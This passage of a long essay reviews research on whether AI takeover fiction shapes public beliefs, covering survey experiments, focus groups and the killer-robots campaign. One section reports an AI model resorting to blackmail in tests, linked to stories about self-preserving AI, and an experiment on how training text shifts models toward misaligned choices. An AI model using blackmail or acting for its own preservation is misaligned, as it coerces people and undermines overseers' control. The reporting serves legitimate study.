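Audiences may not remember a fictional AI's motives, though. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, one viewer recalled being disappointed that the computer in *I, Robot* was a conventional villain bent on taking over the world. Another explained that it was carrying out its instructions to protect people. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that a more accurate plot may not be enough to help viewers understand the danger better.

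A better reply is that people who fear the wrong danger can still take the right precautions. People who fear a hateful machine and people who fear an indifferent one will both want an off switch, limits on what the machine can control and inspectors who don't work for its maker. Nuclear power is a partial precedent. Images of mushroom clouds dominated early ideas about the technology, although a power station can't explode like a bomb. Some participants in the Royal Society workshops thought the fear had helped, because it led people in the industry to take safety seriously.

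This reply works less well for hidden agents. An off switch works whatever the machine's motives are, but somebody first has to notice a reason to use it. People watching for signs of hatred could miss a system that is helpful until its goal conflicts with theirs.

### Distraction from present harms

The third charge would apply even to a film that got the technology right. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial under a headline telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disagrees with the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or its whole future. Other critics add that talk of such risks suits technology companies because it is about what their products might do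 one day, not what they are doing now.

The argument assumes that people have limited attention and give too much of it to vivid stories. A rogue superintelligence is easier to turn into a plot than some of the problems listed in the Royal Society report, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure. One of the researchers interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that thought experiments about superintelligence are easy to talk about, which doesn't mean that the greatest risk lies there. The critics fear that if people worry about a rogue superintelligence, they will worry less about these duller problems and put less pressure on governments and companies to solve them.

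Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether concern shifts in this way. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific and balanced for gender and political ideology. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice.

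In each study, the researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second read about AI's immediate risks, and a third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across topics.

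Participants then judged existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. In Study 3, which used all three measures, participants considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm and thought immediate harm more likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

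The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. The p-values already account for the many tests the researchers ran, so the usual threshold of 0.05 applies.

| Rating | Study and scale | Change in points | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
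| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This did not seem to come at the expense of concern about immediate harm, since six of the seven other ratings also rose, although only one of those rises was statistically significant.

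The exception is the impact of immediate harm in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale and only just missed significance. Study 3 didn't repeat the fall. There are reasons to trust Study 3 more, since it was larger and its participants rated every statement about immediate harm, while those in Study 2 rated only one, picked at random. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with its result. But Study 3 had no British participants, so there could still be a real effect in Britain. Hoes and Gilardi's phrase in the body of the article, "no consistent evidence of distraction", is a fairer summary than their title.

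Hoes announced the result on social media by saying that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the study, objects to that phrase but treats it as a reason to trust the finding, because a researcher who uses it is unlikely to have wanted to defend warnings about extinction. It also argues that people who start worrying about one danger from AI usually worry more about the others. In Study 1, reading about extinction also made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm, which fits that argument.

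These experiments are weaker evidence about fiction than Hoes's phrase implies. Participants read a few headlines that presented the danger as news, whereas a film presents it as invented and holds a viewer's attention for two hours. They also answered in the same survey, so the results don't show the effect of watching takeover stories for years. The control group had presumably grown up with *The Terminator* too. If the films had already distracted the whole public from immediate harm, all four groups would have started with the same lowered concern about it, and comparing them would not reveal this. That is less plausible because every group was highly concerned about immediate harm, but nobody has ratings from a public that never saw the films.

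The ratings also don't measure how newspapers and parliaments divide their limited attention. A survey participant can rate every risk eight out of ten, but a newspaper has one front page and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. Stories could affect what editors and politicians spend time on without changing how worried the public is about bias or job losses. Gilardi says in a University of Zurich statement that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". His data support this for individual opinion, but they don't cover institutions.

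Stories about extinction may also fail to move people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger with their own lives. They report that concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and they tested this with messages of their own. If they are right, takeover stories are a poor way to get the public to act on AI, even if the stories don't reduce concern about its present harms.

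### A related claim about AI models

A separate worry, about machines rather than public belief, is that takeover stories in training text could teach AI models to misbehave. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* (2019) expressed the hope that more varied stories would improve the data behind AI systems. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, reports that the company has used the idea to explain why its model resorted to blackmail in tests. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) describes the cause more broadly, as internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Silicon Canals adds that the 96% blackmail rate came from one artificial scenario, and that Anthropic's researchers also pointed to gaps in the model's safety training.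 The best experiment so far is by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, who trained small models on different mixtures of text and tested whether they chose an aligned or a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. On the main set of questions, a model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The figure was 31% when the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, 51% when they added texts about misaligned AI, and 9% when they added texts about AI behaving well. This is good evidence that writing about AI can influence a model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter removed discussion of AI in general. The rise to 51% also didn't carry over to a second set of questions, for which the researchers had added no matching texts. Long stories were much less effective at teaching good behaviour than short documents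 that described what an AI did and why.

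## The view that fiction is blamed for fears that have other causes

Supporters of the first two views assume that takeover stories have a large effect on what people believe. Supporters of the third view reject this assumption and think that blaming fiction is a convenient way to avoid discussing what people know about companies, governments and past accidents.

### The sci-fi alibi

Jenny Kitzinger, a media researcher at Cardiff University, named the habit of blaming fiction for fears that have other causes in "Questioning the sci-fi alibi", an article for the *Journal of Risk Research*. The article came out of a British project on genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cell research and nanotechnology (engineering on the scale of molecules). The project team interviewed scientists, officials, company representatives and campaigners, collected 641 newspaper articles from the first half of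 2004, and ran 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales (Hughes, Kitzinger and Murdock 2008, *Media Discourses and Framing of Risk*).

The scientists and officials often complained that journalists kept bringing up Frankenstein, and they worried that science fiction was making the public afraid of new technology, which policymakers saw as an obstacle to innovation. One of their examples was "grey goo", a takeover story in which tiny machines copy themselves until they overrun the world. Some journalists expressed a similar view. In January 2004, *The Times* ran a headline describing fears of grey goo as "just fiction".

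Academics have made the same assumption. *Science fiction fears?* (Hughes and Kitzinger, 2008) discusses a 1999 article on cloning that promised to show how dystopian films and stories influence public attitudes, but included no research on members of the public. Researchers for the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, ran ten focus groups on cloning in 1998 and heard many references to science fiction. They concluded that people might be using titles such as *Frankenstein* as metaphors for concerns they already had.

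People who use the sci-fi alibi respond to a question about a technology by explaining why the person asked it. Suppose a farmer asks who will pay if pollen from a modified crop reaches her fields, and an official replies that stories about Frankenstein's monster have frightened people. The official has tried to explain the farmer's state of mind but hasn't said who will pay. Even if the official is right about her, and a silly film got her interested in GM crops, her question can still be sensible and needs an answer.

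This view holds that fiction is not the main source of the fear and that blaming fiction doesn't answer the fear. The second claim can be true even if the first is false. It also fits with Yudkowsky's objection to fictional evidence, since if a film isn't evidence that a danger is real, a warning's resemblance to the film doesn't count against the warning.

### What people gave as their reasons

The focus groups are the project's main evidence about causes. Ten groups began with GM crops and ten with stem cell research, and most went on to discuss the other technologies, so the researchers could hear the same people talk about all three. The table shows the groups' attitudes alongside the newspaper coverage. The coverage figure for stem cells is for articles on human genetics in general.

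| Technology | Newspaper articles that referred to fiction | Participants' main source of information | Usual attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 26% of 39 | Science fiction | Positive, with some caution |
| Stem cells | 13% of 279 | News | Very positive, given safeguards |
| GM crops | 9% of 323 | News | Negative |

Nanotechnology worried people least, although it should have worried them most if science fiction were the main source of fear. They distrusted GM most, yet could hardly think of any fiction about it. When the researchers asked directly, people named *The Day of the Triffids* and, in three groups, "Jack and the Beanstalk".

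This result comes from comparing only three technologies, which differed in many other ways. People knew little about nanotechnology and associated it with keyhole surgery and small gadgets, whereas GM was already in their food. The fiction differed too, since much of what they remembered about nanotechnology came from *Star Trek*, where it heals people. The comparison is therefore evidence against the idea that science fiction in general causes fear, but frightening science fiction may still do so.

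The newspaper percentages are also a little misleading. There were so few articles on nanotechnology that 26% of them is only about ten, while 9% of the GM articles is about 29. A regular newspaper reader would have come across "Frankenstein food" more often than killer nanobots.

People's comments about GM are more persuasive. They objected that companies such as Monsanto were developing it for profit, that it was an American import, and that nobody had consulted them. They remembered the government's handling of BSE ("mad cow disease"). When one participant mentioned the Triffids, another replied that the scary thing was more likely to be a crop "driving a large multinational's profits".

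People gave similar reasons for worrying about the other technologies, citing thalidomide, the atomic bomb and Nazi eugenics. They cited the Iraq war more often than *Frankenstein*, *Brave New World* or *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, because to them it showed that a government could act in secret and not be held to account.

The only participants with strong reservations about nanotechnology were a group of Muslim women, who mentioned science fiction in which machines identify people on sight. They immediately connected this with the suspicion and new laws that Muslims had faced since the attacks of 11 September 2001. They had a picture of the technology from fiction, but their own experience gave them reason to think someone would use it against them. An official who blamed their concern on films would have overlooked that experience.

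The officials' complaint did fit one of the 20 groups fairly well. The people in that group had never heard of stem cell research and got their idea of cloning from films, so they thought a clone would be the same age as the original and blink at the same moment. After the researcher explained the science, they decided that fiction had misled them and asked for scientists to educate people like them.

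In the other groups, people often used fiction to make fears look ridiculous. One woman laughed at the phrase "Franken foods" because it made her think of monster carrots chasing people down the street. Participants were also more willing to believe the hopeful predictions in fiction than the warnings. They pointed out that *Star Trek* had predicted mobile phones, and hoped its predictions about transport would also come true. Some believed that stem cell research had already made face and limb transplants possible. Hughes and Kitzinger link this error to hopeful news reports and years of promises by scientists.

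### The campaign against killer robots

Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, are a harder case for this view. Few real technologies look more like something from a film, and the coalition seeking to ban them calls itself the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. If fiction has created any political cause, the campaign against these weapons should be an example.

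Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, interviewed leading campaigners and observed their main events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She also described the campaign's history in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). The campaign began with roboticists and philosophers who doubted that machines could obey the laws of war. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics, told reporters in 2008 that he could see no way for an autonomous robot to distinguish combatants from civilians. In 2009 he and others founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose mission statement doesn't mention science fiction.

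Established disarmament groups turned down the committee's request for help because they feared that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of spreading Hollywood-style fears. The coalition, led by Human Rights Watch, did not launch until April 2013. In this case the films seem to have held back the people who wanted to give a warning, the opposite of what we would expect if stories prepared the public to listen.

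Greg McNeal, a writer for *Forbes*, still accused the campaign of scaremongering. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014, the roboticist Ronald Arkin criticised it for relying on "pathos" and "hype". Another expert, Nils Melzer, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of demonising the weapons. According to Carpenter, the only speakers who mentioned the Terminator or RoboCop in the formal debate were defending autonomous weapons.

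These critics raised some fair objections. McNeal, for example, reasonably argued that the legal, moral and technical questions were too complex for slogans. But that objection is about the campaign's language, and it doesn't help a government determine whether a machine can recognise a surrendering soldier.

The campaigners openly acknowledged the films. They adopted the name "killer robots" because newspapers were already printing pictures of the Terminator, and one veteran of disarmament campaigns compared the name to an insult worn as armour by its target. Their mascot is a friendly robot called David Wreckham. With governments, they use drier terms such as "meaningful human control".

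Carpenter probably makes the campaign sound a little more detached from fiction than it was. She suggests that editors, not authors, usually choose headlines that mention science fiction. But the sources for her 2016 article include a piece on the campaign's own website titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", by its coordinator, Mary Wareham. The founders' original motives are also hard to verify, because they knew that admitting to an interest in killer-robot films would help their critics. The better evidence that the films didn't inspire them is that they hesitated for years because of the films, since people inspired by the films would have been less likely to hesitate.

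Fiction was also useful to the campaigners because, as Carpenter observes in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, the silliness of science fiction can make an ugly argument less bitter. People who disagreed about matters of life and death could laugh at the same jokes and feel they belonged to the same group of nerds. This has little to do with belief, but it may help opponents keep talking.

Films and television depict many kinds of robots, but people talk about robot uprisings in particular. Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, suspects that people are already uneasy about machines that kill, and that this unease makes uprising stories popular in politics. If she is right, the frequent mention of *The Terminator* in debates about weapons is a result of this unease rather than its cause.

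### Does the label frighten people?

Carpenter tested part of this in a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, which she reported on the academic blog Duck of Minerva. Half of the respondents answered questions about "autonomous weapons" and the other half about "killer robots". A majority opposed the weapons, nearly 40% strongly, and the wording made almost no difference.

The survey also included a question about films people had seen, including *The Terminator*. Half the respondents answered it before giving their opinion of the weapons, so that the film would be fresh in their minds. Good Authority reports that neither this reminder nor having seen the film significantly affected support for the weapons. When asked why they opposed the weapons, most opponents gave moral reasons, such as the need for human judgment, the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for a machine's mistakes, and the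 risk that a tyrant could use such machines.

These results are good evidence that the campaign's name did not create the opposition, but weaker evidence about the films. With 500 people in each half of the sample, a difference of up to about six percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the survey could have missed a small effect. Someone who has never seen *The Terminator* may still know it well from posters, jokes and news reports. Like Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, the survey also can't show how years of such films had already affected everyone who took part.

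Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, questioned how firm public opposition to autonomous weapons was. Human Rights Watch had appealed to the Martens clause, a provision in the laws of war that refers to "the dictates of the public conscience", and Carpenter's survey seemed to support the appeal. Horowitz repeated a version of her question but told some respondents that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives, and support rose. He concluded that opposition depends on context and that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience.

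In a reply on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter argued that researchers can get almost any survey answer by supplying the right assumptions, so the best way to measure what people think is to ask a plain question followed by "why?". She also objected that Horowitz had tested only considerations in the weapons' favour, and had not asked anyone to imagine dead civilians or a robot out of control. In her view, he had measured how far people will set their conscience aside when an expert tells them it would be useful, not the conscience itself. Even in his survey, 48% of those who heard no extra information opposed the weapons and 38% supported them.

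Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so their first answer may not be a settled opinion. In real politics, they will hear arguments from governments and campaigners before they decide. He added that plain questions are biased too. For instance, someone who dislikes all weapons will say no to autonomous ones, and the survey will record this as an objection to autonomy.

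I think each of them is right about a different question, and neither result depends on the other being wrong.

Carpenter's survey records people's opinions before they hear counterarguments, and Horowitz's shows that some people change their minds after hearing them. If films had left people with a fixed dread of armed robots, hearing that the robots would save soldiers' lives should not have made much difference. People who change their minds in response to such information seem more likely to be weighing pros and cons, although films could still have influenced their initial opinions.

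In a later survey experiment on 999 US citizens, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka studied which features of the weapons people object to. Opposition depended heavily on whether people expected the weapons to make more mistakes than weapons under human control. That is a practical concern, which better engineering or testing could partly address.

### Dismissing warnings about AI

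People now give the same reply to warnings about AI in general. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained on the podcast *No Priors* that well-respected people had done damage by spreading a "science fiction narrative" about the end of the world. He also argued that constant pessimism discourages the investment that would make AI safer, but the warnings could have that effect and still be true.

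Hoes's 2025 remark about "sci-fi doom" is a milder case. She had evidence of what the public worries about, but by using the word "sci-fi" she also judged the danger itself, which her experiments had not tested.

People who call a warning science fiction sometimes mean, as a serious objection, that no existing machine can do what the warning describes and nobody knows how to build one that could. Asking them what the machine would need to be able to do helps show whether they mean this. Someone with this objection can answer, and will have to reconsider if a machine later does it. People who worry about AI should ask this question before they accuse someone of using science fiction as an excuse to dismiss a warning, because that accusation is also about the speaker's motives and can just as easily be a way to avoid an argument.

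### Whether people know where their fears come from

The main weakness of this view is that much of its evidence consists of people's own explanations. Horowitz points out that moral attitudes are often unconscious, which makes them hard to put into words. A respondent who says that a machine can't be held accountable might give the same survey answer whether she reasoned her way to that position or had been horrified by killer robots since seeing *The Terminator* at twelve and found the argument about accountability later.

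People can also forget that a belief came from fiction, as Harms did with Disney World. Even when they remember, they have a reason not to mention it. One man in the Cardiff focus groups said his own worry sounded stupid because it sounded like a film. If others felt the same, they would have mentioned the Iraq war and left out the film, and the researchers would have heard more about history than about fiction, whatever had actually caused the fears.

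Hughes and Kitzinger were aware of this problem. They warn that what people say about fiction may be partly meant to show that they are intelligent viewers who can't be fooled, and they note that people who claim not to believe the newspapers go on to rely on them in argument. So they also examined how participants used fiction in passing. This helps, but it can't reveal an influence that never comes up in conversation.

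This objection applies less to the contrast between GM and nanotechnology, because that contrast rests on how worried people were, not on how they explained their worry. But it still can't separate the effect of fiction from everything else that differed between the two technologies. To do that, researchers have to randomly assign people to get the story or not, then compare their beliefs. Carpenter and Kevin Young later tried this with killer robots, in an experiment they summarise for Good Authority.

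## Do stories change beliefs? The mechanisms and the experiments

Young and Carpenter's experiment is one of only a handful on fiction about AI and robots. Researchers have done much more work on stories about crime, illness, politics and the climate, and have proposed three main explanations of how a story might change people's beliefs. The explanations make different predictions, so researchers can, in principle, test them against each other.

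### Absorption, repetition and second-hand experience

The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied "narrative transportation", their term for being so caught up in a story that you stop noticing the room around you. In experiments published in 2000, they had people read "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl. The more absorbed readers agreed more with beliefs the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. They also circled less when asked to mark anything in the story that seemed false. Presenting the story as fact or as fiction made little difference.

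On this explanation, following the events and picturing the scenes takes up attention that a reader would otherwise use to raise objections. Strong feelings about the characters make the events seem more like the reader's own experience, and the reader's beliefs shift to fit them. This would explain why Harms finds that novels make people less defensive than essays do. It also implies that a single gripping film can change a viewer more than years of half-watched television. But Green and Brock mostly measured absorption instead of producing it, and an existing fear of psychiatric patients may have made the story more gripping for some readers.

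Cultivation depends on repetition. George Gerbner and Larry Gross, who developed the theory in the 1970s, were interested in what television programmes have in common. Violent crime is far more common on television than in most people's lives. Heavy viewers see thousands of examples, remember some of them easily, and gradually come to think the world is more dangerous than it is. No single programme has to be gripping, or even memorable. Someone who half-watches a series about rogue machines every week for ten years should change their views if Gerbner and Gross are right, but hardly at all if change depends on absorption. Cultivation also requires a fairly consistent message. If half the machines on television are friendly, heavy viewers have no particular reason to become more afraid of them.

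The political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave offer a third explanation, which they call "synthetic experiences". Few people have seen a war or a coup, and nobody has seen a machine takeover, so people draw on remembered scenes from fiction much as they would on their own past. Harms did this when he told a stranger that Disney didn't own Disney World. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes several experiments in which people who had just read a story used its claims, including false ones, to answer questions about the real world.

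If Daniel and Musgrave are right, a story's influence should depend on what else a person knows about its subject. A hospital drama should affect a nurse, who can remember real wards, less than someone who has never spent a night in hospital. Fiction about AI should therefore have been most influential before people had used any AI, and should lose influence as they gain experience with it. The influence could also grow for a while after the story ends, because people may forget that a scene came from a film before they forget the scene itself.

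### The usual size of the effect

Researchers estimate the size of these effects with meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016) pooled experiments that compared people who received a story with people who did not. Erik Hermann, Michael Morgan and James Shanahan (2021) pooled five decades of research on cultivation. Both teams report average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that it accounts for.

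| Relationship | Average correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Watching more television and holding beliefs that match it (Hermann and colleagues) | 0.11 | 1% |
| Receiving a story and beliefs that match it (Braddock and Dillard) | 0.17 | 3% |
| Receiving a story and attitudes | 0.19 | 4% |
| Receiving a story and intentions | 0.17 | 3% |
| Receiving a story and behaviour | 0.23 | 5% |

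A correlation of 0.10, about the size of the cultivation effect, accounts for 1% of the variation in a belief. If we picked two people at random, the one who watched more television would hold the matching belief more strongly about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The equivalent figure for the effect of stories on beliefs is about 60 in 100. The effect on behaviour looks largest, but only five studies contributed to that estimate.

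These effects are small for any one person, but a small average change can make a larger difference at the extremes. Suppose one person in ten is worried enough about AI to write to a politician. If a film raised everyone's worry by a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ), the proportion would rise to about 14%.

Takeover stories might well have less effect than the average found in these experiments. Many of the stories tested carry a deliberate message, often about health, and researchers usually ask for people's opinions straight afterwards. Studies that find no effect are also harder to publish, which makes the published average too high. Appel and colleagues also mention a finding by David Rapp and his team that people use information from fantastic stories to answer real questions, but less than they use information from stories set in the ordinary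 world. On the other hand, most people know little about how AI works, so they have less knowledge to check a story about it against.

### What is left after a month or a year

A story can prepare people for a danger that lies years ahead only if its effect lasts. Climate fiction is a useful comparison because it also concerns a danger that many readers think of as distant. In a study published in 2018, Matthew Schneider-Mayerson surveyed 161 American readers of climate novels. They were younger, more liberal and more worried about the climate than people who hadn't read any. Many said the books had reminded them how serious the problem was, which suggests that the novels mostly reached people who already agreed. Some associated climate change with such unpleasant feelings that Schneider-Mayerson thought the books might discourage them from acting.

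In a follow-up experiment published in 2020, he and several colleagues chose at random who read a climate story. Right after reading, people were slightly more concerned about global warming on several measures. A month later, the differences had become too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment used short stories, and a novel might have worked better, but anyone who holds the preparation view has to account for this kind of decay.

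Julia Hormes and colleagues (2013) studied a longer book over a longer period. The University of Pennsylvania had asked its new students to read *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, Michael Pollan's account of where American food comes from. Readers and non-readers differed in their attitudes to organic food, meat, corporations and the environmental movement. Most of these differences had disappeared after a year, but readers were still more opposed to farm subsidies and more likely to think the quality of the food supply was declining. The study is weak evidence about novels because Pollan's book is non-fiction and the students decided for themselves whether to read it. At most, it shows that a few specific opinions can persist after a broader change in attitudes has faded.

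A story's effect on beliefs can also grow with time. In 2007 Markus Appel and Tobias Richter found that readers were more persuaded by false claims in a story two weeks after reading it than they were at first. We would expect this if people remember a claim but forget where they picked it up. If takeover stories work the same way, their most lasting effect might be on minor assumptions that viewers never question, such as that a dangerous machine would have a body.

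The lesson people take from a story can also differ from its plot. In experiments published in 2018, Calvert Jones and Celia Paris had some participants read and watch parts of *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, both about young people who rebel against oppressive governments. These participants were about eight percentage points more likely than a group who saw nothing to say that radical acts such as armed rebellion could be justified. Neither violent scenes from an ordinary action film nor news footage of a real protest had the same effect. The fiction seems to have affected participants' views on when people may use force, which didn't require them to believe that the United States would turn into the country in *The Hunger Games*. By analogy, a film about a machine takeover could increase someone's sympathy for people who sabotage data centres without making them think a takeover is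 more likely. As with most of this research, Jones and Paris measured opinions soon after the viewing.

### Heavy viewers and killer robots

There is less research on AI and robots. Young and Carpenter's experiment had the same design and sample size as Carpenter's 2013 survey. In both, half the respondents saw a list of films and series before the questions about weapons, and half saw it afterwards. Again, neither this order nor the name "killer robots" made a significant difference across the whole sample. The two reports probably use the same answers, and if so, they count as one piece of evidence.

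In their later analysis on Good Authority, Young and Carpenter report that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and that their opposition was stronger if they had answered the questions about films first. The effect appeared only among the most devoted viewers. Young and Carpenter infer that a few memes about the Terminator aren't enough, and that science fiction influences people's view of a policy only if they are deeply immersed in it.

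This is plausible, since a reminder can only bring back something that is already there. But the experiment doesn't test what films do to people, because Young and Carpenter didn't assign anyone to watch one. They controlled the order of the questions, while the respondents had decided years earlier how much science fiction to watch. The order may also have affected how many films people reported, since half the sample recalled their viewing just after answering questions about armed robots, which could have jogged their memories.

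A result that appears only in a subgroup also needs replication more than most. Suppose one respondent in ten counted as a devoted fan, leaving 100 people, about 50 for each question order. If half of all fans opposed the weapons, chance alone could easily produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points between two groups of that size. A researcher who checked ten separate subgroups for an effect that didn't exist would also have a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. Young and Carpenter had a good theoretical reason to look at fans, but confirming the result would require defining a fan in advance and surveying several hundred new ones.

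### Pictures of Skynet

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, ran a larger experiment in March 2020 with a representative sample of 1,936 American adults. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI could improve lives, that it "could spell the end of humanity", or both. Separately, the researchers gave each person either no picture or one of three sets:

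- the Amazon and Apple voice assistants, Alexa and Siri;
- two friendly-looking personal robots that companies had really built;
- machines from films, namely a Terminator, the logo of Skynet (the computer network that starts the war in those films) and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film.

Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. Bingaman and colleagues combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, where higher meant more support for AI. The pictures made no significant difference on their own (p = .25). Even the sentence about the end of humanity had little effect. People who read it scored 2.41 on average, compared with 2.50 for people who read only the definition, and that gap could be due to chance.

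The effect of the pictures depended slightly on the text people read. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the warning and saw the film villains, and highest, at 2.70, among those who read about progress and saw Alexa and Siri. This gap of about half a point is the largest between any two of the sixteen groups, which had about 120 people each. The researchers suggest that people may not know what to conclude from a picture of a Terminator until they read a text that explains it. If so, images from films have little effect by themselves, but journalists and campaigners can later use them.

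Glancing at a logo is very weak exposure to fiction. It can't absorb anyone in a story, and it adds almost nothing to what people have already seen in decades of television. The definition of AI that every participant read may also have narrowed the differences between groups, since it described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", which already sounds like science fiction. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether newspapers frighten readers by printing pictures of the Terminator, but a poor test of whether the film had already frightened them.

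### A gentle robot, two weeks later

Appel and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch a whole film, either *Robot & Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief with dementia and the robot that looks after him, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists who interview a man who says he is building a time machine. Both films came out in 2012, lasted about an hour and a half and had the same public rating. The students also found them about equally absorbing (5.18 and 5.21 out of 7). Any difference between the groups is therefore unlikely to have come simply from one film being better.

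Afterwards, the students who had seen the robot film had a much clearer idea of what a care robot could do, scoring one point higher on a five-point scale. The difference was still 0.97 points about two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use such a robot. That difference was 0.16 points immediately and 0.12 after two weeks. The study had so few participants that the true effect could have been a moderate change in either direction.

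Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robots. Students with a clearer idea felt that such robots fitted their values better, and those who felt this were more willing to use them. Only the first link rests on random assignment. The last is also nearly true by definition, because a student who says that care robots are "in line with my principles" will naturally say that she could imagine using one. The researchers acknowledge that some students may have disliked the idea more once they understood it.

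This result gives some support to the preparation view's claim that a story supplies a picture, and it shows that the picture lasts at least two weeks. It doesn't show that the picture changes what people want or do. The robot in the film is also friendly. Appel and colleagues expect that a film about the dangers of human arrogance might have a more negative effect, but they didn't test one.

In an earlier experiment, Martina Mara and Appel found that people who had read a short story about a robot thought the robot less eerie than did people who had read a leaflet with no story. So in the best experimental evidence that fiction changes people's feelings about robots, the fiction made people more comfortable with them.

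### Influence or taste

Surveys cover many more people than film experiments do, and they record years of ordinary viewing. But they share a weakness with Scrivner's study of film fans in the pandemic, which is that viewers choose what to watch. If science fiction fans were more afraid of AI, the films might have frightened them, or people who were already worried might enjoy seeing their worries on screen. This is hard to adjust for because researchers can't easily measure a taste for a kind of story separately from watching it.

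Interviewing the same people twice gives slightly better evidence of whether stories change beliefs. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) re-interviewed 1,205 participants from the experiment with pictures about six months later. How often people watched science fiction predicted neither their initial support for AI nor any change in it. Following technology news predicted an increase in support.

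The association with science fiction viewing varied with people's other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the model predicted a score of 2.89 out of 4 for frequent science fiction viewers and 2.30 for those who rarely watched any. Among frequent viewers, it predicted 1.77 for those who often talked about technology with friends and family and 2.65 for those who seldom did. Brewer and colleagues suspect that favourable news makes the friendly machines in films seem more believable, while people tend to talk about the frightening ones. They warn against making too much of these results. The three interactions they tested added less than 1% to the variation their model explained and, like the result for fans of killer-robot films, need replication.

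If Brewer and colleagues are right about the news, the combination of films and news could now reduce support instead of increasing it. In 2020, 55% of the news reports they examined presented AI as progress and 33% as a danger, but coverage in 2026 is more alarming.

Respondents in the first interviews also gave the first thing they thought of when they heard "artificial intelligence". Science fiction came up in 11% of answers, and 35 people out of 1,936 named the Terminator or Skynet. Another 13% mentioned some danger, but only 56 people (about 3%) spoke of AI taking over or ending the world. Only 1% mentioned both science fiction and a danger, and people who thought of a film were no more hostile to AI than anyone else. The interviews took place before ChatGPT, and one short answer can't reveal everything on a person's mind, but these answers don't suggest that the public was preoccupied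 with Skynet.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues came closer to finding an influence. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), they held focus groups and surveyed more than 1,200 Americans. They describe the public's knowledge of AI as patchy, and they found that people's beliefs about AI in entertainment were related to their beliefs about AI in reality. People may have carried beliefs over from the films. But someone who learned from the news to see AI as dangerous may also be more inclined to call a menacing film realistic, and a survey at a single point in time can't show which came first.

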